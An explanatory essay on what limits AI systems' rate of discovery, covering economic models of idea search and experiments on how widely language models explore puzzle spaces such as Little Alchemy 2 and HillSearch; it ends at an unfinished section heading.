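# What Limits AI Systems' Ability to Make New Discoveries: Exploration, Compute or Reasoning Speed

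## What counts as a discovery, and the steps that produce one

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text. Researchers now use them to look for new proofs, software flaws, drug candidates and faster algorithms, but for some time the models seemed to discover nothing, which was puzzling. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that models with almost every known fact in memory "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". He is quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a longer, earlier version of his point. In it, Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would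 see a cure in the connection, and he asked why the models had not done so.

The premise of that question no longer holds in 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists three problems from well-known collections of open mathematical questions that were solved with AI help that year. AI tools also found most of the extra flaws that came to light in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

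Progress has been very uneven, though, and METR found no clear acceleration in the design of algorithms. The question is now what limits the rate of discovery. AI systems might explore too few untried options or choose badly among them. They might also have too little computation to reason with, reason too slowly, or run too few experiments. Each of these limits affects a particular step in the work, so it helps to set out the steps before looking at any evidence.

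### The definition

METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including inventions, more efficient algorithms, proofs and newly found security flaws. The work can be done by an AI system alone or by people with AI help. A secret result, such as a cheaper way to train models that an AI company keeps to itself, doesn't count, though METR thinks it quite plausible that companies have such results. All discoveries count equally, so finding a minor bug in a file-transfer tool adds as much to the tally as settling a famous conjecture.

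Some people want a stricter test. In early 2025 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, publicly asked for examples of insights from language models that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and appeared nowhere else, including in the training text. Cole Wyeth, whose claim had prompted the request, predicted that nobody would produce an example. He thought the models could solve unfamiliar problems with standard methods but could not do novel research. Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that examples existed. His test is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search everything a model trained on.

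Philosophers also disagree about who deserves credit for a discovery. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a "cognitivist" position, which holds that only those with capacities such as competence, reflective awareness or general understanding can be discoverers, and so rules out AI systems. They reject this position and tie discovery to dealing successfully with gaps in knowledge. The disagreement matters little for the question of how quickly AI systems make discoveries, because a proof that survives checking adds to public knowledge whether or not its author understood it.

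### From proposal to record

Scientists often describe research as a cycle. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) gives one version, in which researchers form hypotheses, build tools, analyse data and communicate the results. That version combines activities that use quite different resources, so a finer division is more useful here. A person or system proposes an option, reasons about it, chooses whether to test it, runs the test, judges the result and keeps what it learned.

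One example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model to a fixed standard of predicting unseen text as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. A proposal might be a new rule for how much to adjust the model at each training step. Every possible training recipe has a running time, but nobody knows most of these times in advance. Economists call this kind of mapping from options to their values a landscape. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, describes a community of farmers who choose how deep to plant and how often to water, and who learn what a method yields only by trying it. Exploration means trying options of unknown value to learn about them, instead of reusing one known to work. The farmers explore too little because copying a neighbour is safe and much of the benefit of an experiment goes to the people watching.

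Two measures describe how well a system produces options. Coverage, also known as pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 200 problems and gets at least one solution for 60 of them, its coverage at *k* = 10 is 30%. Reach is the part of the undiscovered options that a system could find with unlimited attempts. Extra attempts can raise coverage, but the system will never find options outside its reach.

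Reasoning comes between the proposal and the test. The researcher or the model works out what a change would do and fixes anything else it would break. For an AI system, this uses inference compute, the total computation used to run a trained model, whether in one long chain of reasoning or in many parallel attempts. Reasoning speed, the amount of sequential reasoning a system completes per hour of clock time, also affects this step. In mathematics, this step is most of the work, since the usual way to test an idea for a proof is to try to write the proof.

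Researchers can rarely test every idea, so they have to choose. Research taste is the ability to tell, before testing, which ideas or experiments are likely to be informative or to succeed. Developers of automated research systems try to build a version of it into software. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates hypotheses with estimated originality scores, removes those that fail checks of logic and feasibility, and uses specialised agents to criticise the rest and propose variations. It then ranks the remaining hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and likely impact, and prepares the highest-ranked for experiments first. These scores are only useful if they predict which experiments will be informative or succeed, and a pipeline can produce confident rankings that don't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)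 models AI systems that help to improve AI, and gives a lack of taste in these systems as one reason why human researchers might remain the scarce input.

In the speedrun, the test is a training run, which uses experimental compute, meaning computation for testing ideas rather than thinking of them. In much of biology or chemistry, the test is a laboratory experiment, which no amount of computation can fully replace.

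The next step is to check whether the idea worked. This takes a verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether a candidate result is correct or better, such as a proof checker, a timed benchmark or a laboratory assay. The speedrun has an excellent verifier, consisting of a clock and a fixed accuracy target, but most science has nothing like it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that physicists, chemists and biologists typically rely on the qualitative judgement of their peers, and that fields with a single number to track generally have one because their results are easy to validate. This is a reason to be a little wary of the evidence, because the discovery rates we can plot come mostly from fields where results are easy to judge. Verifiers also matter during training. METR suggests, as one possible explanation of why Patel's puzzle went away, that developers moved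 from training models on human writing to training them against outcomes they could check.

The last step is to keep what was learned from the test, including from failures. When a speedrun entrant sets a record, the next entrant can start from it. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay that takes up Patel's question, argues that language models are worse placed because they are frozen, meaning that their makers do not let them change with experience after training. He knew of no person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, who had ever produced a major novelty. He proposes a software loop in which one model draws pairs of concepts from a store and looks for non-obvious links between them. Another model critiques the results, and those that survive go back into the store, where they can be combined with everything else. The design relies on judging being easier than generating,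 just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. It would be expensive because almost all pairs lead nowhere, and Gwern's rough upper bound for the extra cost was 20 to 1. Deployed models are still generally frozen in 2026, so freezing can't be an absolute bar to discovery. It may still slow discovery down, or mean that people have to remember the results or keep them in files outside the model.

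People can also do some of these steps without being mentioned in the announcement. Several discoveries credited to AI came from very generic prompts, and METR warns that such prompts can hide the human expertise involved in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

### Compute and speed

People use "compute" and "speed" for three quantities that can vary separately in practice: the total amount of reasoning, the amount of sequential reasoning per hour, and the computation used for experiments.

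Suppose a hundred copies of a model work on a problem for one hour. Together they do a hundred model-hours of reasoning, but no chain of thought runs longer than an hour. If the problem consists of independent guesses, as Gwern thinks the search for distant connections largely does, the hundred copies do as well as one copy running for a hundred hours, and they finish ninety-nine hours sooner. If every step depends on the result of the one before, most of the copies are useless, and only faster reasoning will produce the answer sooner. Doubling the speed lets one copy finish the same chain in half the time, with the same total reasoning.

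Experimental compute supplies neither of these, though it often competes with them for the same processors. An AI company that uses more of its chips for trial training runs has fewer left for running models that reason. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat experimental compute, inference compute and training compute (which produces the model) as separate inputs, any of which could hold back the rest. They cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape the models it released, and only 10% to final training runs. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. The number of chips a company owns is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning its AI systems do for research.

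### Bottlenecks and elasticities

If a research cycle takes 2 hours of thinking and 10 hours of testing, halving the thinking time shortens the cycle from 12 hours to 11, while halving the testing time shortens it to 7. Even instantaneous thinking would leave a 10-hour cycle. Testing is the bottleneck here, meaning an input so scarce that increasing the other inputs helps little.

Elasticity puts a number on this. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. For an output *Y* and an input *X*, Cunningham and colleagues write it as

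ε = ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X* = (∂*Y*/∂*X*) · (*X*/*Y*).

If output is the number of cycles per day and the steps follow one another, the elasticity of output with respect to a step's speed equals that step's share of the total time. One percent faster thinking therefore gives about 0.17% more cycles (2/12), and one percent faster testing about 0.83% more (10/12). Once thinking takes only 1 hour out of 11, its elasticity drops to about 0.09. Computer scientists know the general formula for such partial speed-ups as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same result for two algorithms whose compute requirements add up. When one of them needs very little compute, the elasticity with respect to its efficiency approaches zero.

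The example counts cycles, but the goal is discoveries. Suppose two extra hours of thinking per cycle doubled the chance that the test succeeds. The cycle would grow to 14 hours, but discoveries per day would still rise by about 71%, the same gain as halving the testing time. Thinking can therefore be the scarce input even when testing takes up most of the day.

Whether extra thought can do this depends on the field. Cunningham contrasts a random landscape, in which each option's value is independent of the others, with a regular one, in which hidden structure lets a clever searcher predict distant values from those already seen. He suggests that finding new species and reading out a genome are near the random end, where intelligence adds little beyond keeping track of what has been tried. He places protein folding and the search for candidate drugs near the regular end, where he expects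 AI to help a great deal. His essay is a draft that argues from models and examples, so its placement of any particular field is open to dispute.

The same disagreement appears in writing on laboratory science. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a "validation bottleneck" in which the cost of generating a hypothesis approaches zero while the cost of physically testing it hardly changes, so AI-generated hypotheses accumulate untested. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* accepts that physical experiments may remain the slowest step, but stresses that AI can review far more earlier results than any single investigator and use them to design better experiments. The disagreement depends on how far better-chosen experiments can replace additional ones, which may differ between fields such as immunology and metallurgy.

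Some of the difference between fields may also come from how well each field is recorded. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests that people may spend more on inference in some fields and that some problems may suit language models better, but also that companies may disclose less in some areas and that the data on certain fields may be poor.

The limiting step can also change within one field. If robots or better simulations cut the 10 hours of testing to 1, the cycle takes 3 hours, two of them spent thinking. A laboratory that was right to ignore reasoning speed before would now gain more from faster reasoning than from speeding up the tests further.

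## How the space of possible ideas limits what search can find

Extra thinking can replace testing only if known results provide information about untried options. Cunningham's draft essay places locally correlated landscapes between random ones, where the values of options are unrelated, and regular ones, where a hidden pattern links them. In a locally correlated landscape, similar options have similar values, but the correlation weakens as the options become less similar.

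Cunningham expects better reasoning to add only a little in this middle case, and a great deal only where there is hidden structure. His essay relies on other people's models of search and economic growth, which show how strong each limit is.

### Independent draws

Cunningham's examples of random landscapes include the search for new viruses and planets, and a simple kind of plant breeding where the breeder just keeps seed from the last crop's highest-yielding plants. This breeder's progress depends on how many plants fit in the field and how fast they grow. AI could make each test cheaper or quicker, but it couldn't pick better plants to test.

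Economists studied this kind of search long before language models. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques from a probability distribution. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), each researcher has ideas at a fixed average rate, the distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats every previous idea for the same product. As the best technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so more and more researchers are needed to maintain the same rate of patenting.

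Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows how quickly it gets harder to beat the best idea found so far. After *K* independent draws, the next one sets a record with a probability of about 1/*K*, whatever the shape of the distribution, because each draw, including the new one, is equally likely to be the best. The chance is about 1% after 100 draws and about 0.01% after 10,000.

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in *N* draws:

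1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* ≈ ln *N* + 0.58.

That is 5.2 records in 100 draws and 9.8 in 10,000, so running a hundred times as many tests less than doubles the number of record-breaking discoveries.

The value of those records depends on the distribution's upper tail, or how common extremely good options are. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*). Each new record then beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The expected best value is therefore also ln *N* + 0.58, which rises from 5.2 to 9.8. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², so very good options are much more common. Each new record is then worth twice the old one on average, and the best value grows about tenfold. If values have a ceiling, the first hundred draws usually get close to it, and later draws can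 improve on them very little.

| Distribution of values | Expected best of 100 draws | Expected best of 10,000 draws | Elasticity of the best value at 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | about 0.0001 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | about 0.1 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 17.7 | 177 | 0.5 |

How much cheaper tests help also depends on the tail. In a simple model by Cunningham, a searcher keeps testing until the expected gain from one more test no longer covers its cost. If tests become a hundred times cheaper, the record at which the searcher stops rises by only 4.6 under the exponential distribution, but a hundredfold under the Pareto distribution.

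When the flow of patents is constant, productivity can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement. Kortum showed that this requires a Pareto distribution. With an exponential tail, the same growth in research would make the rate of productivity growth fall towards zero.

His model also suggests that if AI simply multiplied the number of attempts, the gain would be temporary. Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts and is adding 100 a year, which gives about 0.1 expected records in the next year. If AI systems raise the pace to 1,000 attempts a year, the expected number rises to about 0.7 in the first year but falls back to 0.1 by the tenth, because the faster search also raises the record that new attempts have to beat.

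### Aiming near or far from known results

Search is easier in most fields, because similar designs tend to perform similarly. Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, modelled this case by treating the mapping from choices to outcomes as the path of a Brownian motion, a jagged curve that describes random movement. In the standard version, the difference in value between two points has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between them.

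Suppose a searcher knows the values at two points a distance *X* apart. The best estimate for any point between them lies on the straight line joining the two values, and its variance at a distance *d* from either point is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. If the points are 8 units apart, the variance is 2 at the midpoint. At 4 units beyond the outermost known point, the best estimate is the value at that point, and the variance is 4.

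Each estimate depends only on the results of the two nearest experiments, so a system that remembers every experiment in the field makes the same prediction as one that remembers only those two. Cunningham therefore thinks intelligence is not the constraint here.

As Cunningham notes, search in Callander's model can still get stuck at a local optimum, an option that is better than its neighbours but worse than others further away. Callander and Matouschek (2019), in *The Risk of Failure*, added risk aversion and found a "performance trap", in which agents with poor results choose not to experiment and so never learn how to improve. These agents would benefit if search took fewer resources or if they tolerated more risk, even without better reasoning.

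In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) used the same kind of path to ask how novel a research question should be. In their model, questions are points on a line and the path gives the answers. Callander's searchers want the best outcome, but society in this model wants good answers to as many questions as possible. Each discovery improves society's guesses about related questions, and society acts only on guesses that are precise enough. The benefit of a discovery peaks at an intermediate distance from known results, because a very close one adds little that people couldn't already have guessed, while a very distant one leaves a wide gap in which their guesses stay poor.

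Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, gives a convenient formula for this. Let *q* be the largest variance at which people will still act on a guess. A discovery at a distance *d* beyond the frontier of knowledge is then worth

*d* − *d*²/(6*q*)

for distances up to 3*q*. The first term counts the newly covered questions, and the second subtracts a penalty for imprecise guesses. If *q* is 10, the benefit peaks at a distance of 30, where it is worth 15. Research costs pull the best choice down to somewhere between 20 and 30.

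In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a researcher searches a band of possible answers centred on the likeliest one, and succeeds if the true answer lies inside the band. The effort required rises with the square of the band's width, so raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% takes about six times as much effort. It also rises in proportion to the variance, so a question twice as far beyond the frontier takes twice as much effort for the same chance of success. The search fails when the true answer is unexpected, because the researcher concentrates on the answers that looked most likely.

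In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers who follow their own rewards take shorter steps and fail more often than would be best for society. Each step leaves a gap too narrow to be worth filling later, so knowledge extends outward one step at a time. Carnehl and Schneider argue that a patient funder can sometimes do better by paying for a "moonshot", a discovery so far from existing knowledge that it has little immediate value but gives later researchers a gap worth filling. Gans disputes this in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, where he finds that, in a simplified version of the model, leaping ahead and then filling the gap is never socially optimal in a direct comparison. Excessive caution may therefore hold back discovery in fields that work this way, but it is doubtful that moonshots would help.

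*A Quest for AI Knowledge* examines how AI would change how far from existing knowledge scientists aim. Gans assumes an AI tool that perfectly answers every question between two known points if those points are close enough together, but gives no help beyond the frontier. For example, if scientists know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the tool can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

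If *q* = 10 again and research is free, scientists without AI aim 30 units out, for a benefit of 15. With a tool that has a range of 10, a discovery 10 units out would be worth only 10, so they ignore the tool. With a range of 20, a discovery 20 units out is worth 20, because the tool answers everything in between without error. Scientists then aim 20 units out instead of 30, which Gans calls working "to the AI". With a range of 40, they aim 40 units out. Better AI can thus make research less ambitious before it makes it more ambitious, although the initial decline disappears if research is expensive enough.

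Gans assumes that AI only fills gaps between known points, which is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems solved with AI help in 2026, unless a new proof counts as filling such a gap. He also models AI as a tool for people who apply knowledge rather than for researchers. His model is therefore better evidence about which questions human scientists will choose than about how well an AI system can search.

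### Hidden structure

Reasoning helps much more when a simple rule generates a complicated landscape. The NK model, which Cunningham borrows from work on evolution, is an example. A design has *N* yes-or-no features, and its value is the average of *N* contributions. Each contribution depends on one feature and up to *K* others.

With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible designs. If *K* is 19, each feature's contribution depends on the whole design, and the landscape is random. If *K* is 2, each contribution depends on only three features, which have eight possible combinations, so 20 × 8 = 160 numbers determine the value of every design. A researcher who knew which features interact could work out the whole landscape from at most 160 well-chosen tests, assuming no measurement error. If the researcher treated the designs as unrelated, the same tests would reveal only the values of the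 designs tested.

More structure doesn't always make reasoning more valuable. If *K* is 0, no features interact, so a researcher can change one feature at a time, keep whatever helps and reach the best design within 20 changes. If *K* is 2, this method can stop short of the best design because no single change improves the one it has reached. Reasoning is most valuable where there is a pattern that simple trial and error can't exploit. In an older part of his draft, Cunningham expects AI to bring little improvement to haircutting or cooking, because people quickly find good methods by themselves. He expects more in farming, medicine and chip design, where the landscapes have many separate peaks, if AI can reveal where the peaks are.

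Scientific theories give people this kind of knowledge. Cunningham's example is Newtonian mechanics, which lets engineers predict the stability of an unbuilt bridge. A theory can also change the kind of landscape a field searches. The plant breeder who selects only by yield learns nothing about untested plants, but a breeder who could predict yield from genes would be searching a regular landscape of the same plants.

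Cunningham therefore argues that AI can be useful even where evaluation is expensive, contrary to a view he attributes to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, two leaders of Google's AI research. Drug trials and training runs for large models are both expensive, and a good prediction saves more when each test costs more. The view he rejects is still partly right, because someone has to pay for the tests from which a model learns the pattern. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relied on structures that scientists had already determined by experiment.

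### Combinations

Many new ideas combine old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows with knowledge. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models growth this way and concludes that possible ideas are so abundant that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn them into usable ones. Weitzman's example, recounted in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, is Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before one worked, and the bulb then became a component for further inventions. In Weitzman's model, a machine that only proposes more combinations adds to a supply of ideas that is already too large to process.

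Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. If their values are independent draws from the exponential distribution used earlier, the best recipe has an expected value of about 14.4 with 20 ingredients and 28.3 with 40. Doubling the ingredients nearly doubles the best value because it squares the number of recipes, from about a million to about a trillion. Steady percentage growth in the number of ingredients can then produce steady percentage growth in productivity without Kortum's Pareto tail. But if values are lognormal, which makes very good recipes more common, growth keeps accelerating.

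Nobody can test a trillion recipes. Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate. He repeats the economist George Akerlof's joke that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream", and observes that chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line of play. This is plausible, but it conflicts with his model, which draws the value of each recipe independently, so nobody could reject a recipe without testing it. Quick rejection requires some knowledge of which ingredients go together, and Jones leaves recipes with related values to future work.

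Patent records somewhat favor Jones's model over Kortum's. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of record-breaking ideas, which fits the roughly 40,000 patents granted to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 the number had risen to 186,000. Jones's model predicts a rising flow because each new idea is a smaller proportional improvement. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. Jones also cites a text-based measure of breakthrough patents, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

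### Directed search and the evidence from a field's history

Researchers rarely choose ideas at random. Cunningham points out that if search were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. In Jones's model, people need the ingredients first, so nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't explain how people choose among the ingredients they already have.

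Cunningham describes a model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb that does include this choice. An inventor starts with a probability of success for each of a finite set of alternatives, and AI changes those probabilities. This tends to shorten the time to success and increase research effort. The gain comes from ranking candidates before testing them, so it requires something known beforehand that predicts which candidates will succeed.

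Researchers can also run out of combinations they know to be promising. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, studied models in which researchers learn from past successes which components work well together, and gradually exhaust the promising combinations unless someone discovers new connections. He found that US patents had made fewer new connections among technologies since the 1950s. But Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which the share of patents with a new combination of technologies rose from half in the 1800s to over three quarters in recent decades. The patent record therefore doesn't settle whether inventors are running out of useful combinations.

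Researchers can test more directly what kind of landscape a field has by hiding some known results and trying to predict them from the rest. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average, the landscape looks random. If they are good only for options close to known ones, it looks locally correlated. If they are good even far from any known result, that suggests hidden structure. A failure to predict is weaker evidence than a success, because there may be a pattern too subtle for current methods to find. For example, protein structures looked much less predictable before AlphaFold.

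The frequency of records is another clue. A thousand independent draws should produce about 7.5 records. If a field has had 60 in that many attempts, its researchers are probably choosing well or building on each other's work. This test requires counting failed attempts too, which researchers often don't publish.

Cunningham suggests using past progress as a guide to future progress, reasoning that fields with many separate peaks keep improving as people find higher ones. He cites a study by Sherry and Thompson, which found that nearly half of algorithm families had seen virtually no progress, while 14% had improved by orders of magnitude more than computer hardware. But a lack of past progress is hard to interpret. In channel coding, the design of codes that protect data from errors in transmission, engineers know they are very close to a theoretical limit, so even a perfect search could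 find little more. Where nobody knows the limit, decades without improvement could mean that the best method is already in use, or that a much better one lies far from anything people have tried.

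## How widely AI systems explore

If a much better method is very different from anything people have tried, an AI system will find it only by exploring widely. Researchers have tested how widely language models explore by giving them games with hidden solutions and a limited number of moves. Many of the models, though not all, settled too early on the first decent option they found. It's uncertain how well these results apply to research.

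### Combining elements

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used a video game called Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements, but only about one in 75 possible pairs (3,452 of 259,560) produces anything.

Human players found 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. Five models also had 500 attempts each and were given the rules, their current elements and the results of earlier attempts. Llama 3.1 8B found 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. Two models that reason at length before answering beat the human average, with DeepSeek-R1 finding 85 and OpenAI's o1 finding 177. The paper's abstract describes o1 as the only model that outperformed people, but DeepSeek-R1's lead over them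 was also statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues then looked at how players chose elements. One strategy is to favour elements the player has rarely used. The researchers gave each element a score of √(log *T* / (*t* + 1)), where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* is the number that used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used nine times scores 0.7. The other strategy is to favour elements that open up many further combinations, a property psychologists call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

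People used both strategies. Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, led the weaker models to try more new pairs and improved their results moderately, but most of the new pairs produced nothing. Besides variety, these models needed to judge which untried pairs were likely to produce something, a skill close to research taste.

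The "too fast" in the title comes from a study of the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. The activity that best predicted the model's choice was at layer 1, the signal for how rarely it had used an element was strongest at layer 2, and the signal for empowerment was strongest at layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model more or less decides before it has worked out which elements are empowering. But when they disabled the unit most closely linked to empowerment, empowerment guided the model's choices less, so the late signal must have had some influence. They acknowledge that the underlying cause is still unclear.

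The reasoning models plausibly did better because they reasoned more. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning than GPT-4o and spent more of it reviewing past attempts and predicting outcomes. Changing the prompts did not significantly help the weaker models. If so, too little inference compute can be part of the reason a model explores too little. The comparison can't prove that more reasoning caused the better results, because the reasoning models were also trained differently. Players have also published the game's recipes online, so a model might remember some of them.

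### Searching with few queries

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on abstract puzzles, where remembered facts are much less useful. A model could make a fixed number of queries, and its score was the best value it found divided by the best possible value. Each puzzle had a trap, a mediocre solution that was easy to find early.

In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. In the main version, the curve has seven hills, none higher than 5, and a narrow spike 20 high. The spike is taller than every hill only over a stretch about a quarter of a unit wide. A model that keeps searching around the first hill it finds will miss the spike, but 38 queries spread evenly over the range are about 0.26 apart and will usually hit it.

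In TreeSearch, the model follows branches from a starting point and learns the value of each place it visits. A trap branch rises to 8 in the first seven queries but reaches only 16 after forty. A good branch starts lower, at 1, but gains 4 with each further query and reaches 45 after twelve. Two queries on a branch are enough to tell which kind it is, since a good branch has then reached 5 and a trap only 3. The main version has six branches leaving the start, so a careful searcher could check them all with twelve queries.

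MaxSatSearch gives the model 15 on-off switches and reports how many of 120 hidden conditions each combination of switch positions satisfies. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which requires four particular switches to be in the right positions. Flipping one switch at a time gives little guidance, because the score jumps only when all four are right. A random combination satisfies this condition one time in 16, so 24 random combinations have a 79% chance of satisfying it at least once.

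JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple heuristics that take a few lines of code. The HillSearch heuristic spreads 80% of its queries over the range and uses the rest near the best point found. The MaxSatSearch heuristic tries random settings for half the budget, then flips single switches in the best setting. The TreeSearch heuristic picks its next place at random but favours continuations of places that scored well. The table gives average scores with 48 queries.

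| System | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple heuristic | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The heuristics won on every puzzle. Records of individual runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, show how it lost. In HillSearch, it explored for about six queries and then stayed near a low hill. In TreeSearch, it usually followed a branch to the end, whether or not the branch was promising. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time.

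Larger query budgets often helped little. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 on TreeSearch with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60. GPT-5 improved on that puzzle, from 0.58 to 0.77, so the weakness isn't equally severe in every model. On HillSearch, however, GPT-5's average fell from 0.85 with 36 queries to 0.72 with 48. Each average comes from only 50 runs, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

Reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5-mini did worse with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning on all three puzzles, the opposite of what the Little Alchemy results would suggest. The structure of the tasks may explain part of the difference. In Little Alchemy, the meanings of the words give clues about which pairs will work, so a model can rule out some pairs without trying them. HillSearch has no clues to where the spike is, so the main thing a model can work out is that it should look everywhere.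 This can't be the whole explanation, because TreeSearch has a pattern that a careful reasoner could exploit, and GPT-5-mini did worse with more reasoning there too.

### Splitting the budget and summarising the history

JafariRaviz and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the model unchanged. The first divides the budget between separate runs. Instead of making 48 queries in one run, the model makes 24 in each of two runs, 16 in each of three or 12 in each of four. The runs share no information, and only the best result counts.

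Splitting a search into separate runs should not help a good searcher. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that the best possible strategy for a single run is always at least as good as splitting. Their proof for HillSearch is that one run could make all the same queries as the separate runs combined, and so find the same best point. A single run can also use what it learned from earlier queries to choose later ones, while separate runs can't learn from each other.

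Even so, splitting the queries across several runs usually helped. With 48 queries, GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 in one run to 0.94 in four, almost as good as the heuristic. The theorem concerns the best possible strategy, so the gain shows how far GPT-5's strategy was from the best. Starting again forced it to leave a bad branch it would otherwise have followed.

A second result describes when this happens. Suppose a run's chance of success is *c* · *x*^*α*, where *x* is its share of the budget, *c* is at most 1 and *α* is between 0 and 1, so that doubling the budget less than doubles the chance. For any number of runs, splitting the budget among them then raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but only if the total budget is below some threshold. If *c* is 0.4 and *α* is 0.5, one run with the full budget succeeds 40% of the time. A run with a quarter of the budget succeeds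 20% of the time, but at least one of four such runs succeeds 59% of the time.

Runs can also be too short. GPT-5 scored 0.93 on TreeSearch when 36 queries were split across three runs, but only 0.65 when they were split across four. A good branch takes twelve queries to finish, and four runs get only nine each, which caps the score at 0.73. On MaxSatSearch, splitting the queries made little difference to GPT-5's score and sometimes lowered it. A user who doesn't know how many queries a promising line of search needs therefore can't be sure how many runs to use.

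The second remedy is to replace the full record of queries with a summary at regular intervals. JafariRaviz and colleagues suspected that a long record made the model return to its early choices. They tested summaries only on Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries, its best scores rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch, but they were all still lower than the heuristics' scores.

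These summaries shortened the record and also guided the model's search. The HillSearch version sorted the points by position, identified the unexplored gaps and included a prompt to consider whether the model was stuck near a low hill. It contained no new facts about the curve, but it did some of the planning for the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shorter record or the guidance produced the gain.

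Both remedies used the same number of queries as before, so at least some of the weakness comes from how people run the models. People can reduce it without new training or more tests.

### Training on human judgement and training on outcomes

Cunningham (2026) suggests in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that the value of searching widely with a model depends on how it was trained. Developers traditionally trained models on human judgement, using ratings from paid workers or customers. He calls these models "knowledge-sharing" because they can pass on what experts know but rarely go beyond it. One answer from such a model tells the user roughly what an expert would think, and further answers add little.

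"Knowledge-creating" models learn from results in the world, such as whether a program runs faster. This reward isn't capped at the level of human expertise, so Cunningham thinks it can be worth using billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a single problem. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly edit an algorithm to improve it. It found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Cunningham treats the two types of model as ends of a continuum. His evidence is a list of successes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from wider exploration.

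He also speculates that most problems people bring to a model are versions of a few dozen deep problems, or even a dozen. To solve an ordinary problem, the model only has to recognise its type and apply the best known method. If he's right, going straight to a familiar method is sensible in nearly all everyday use, and is a fault only when the aim is to improve on the best known method. A model could therefore be very useful at work with little practice at exploring.

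### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the search

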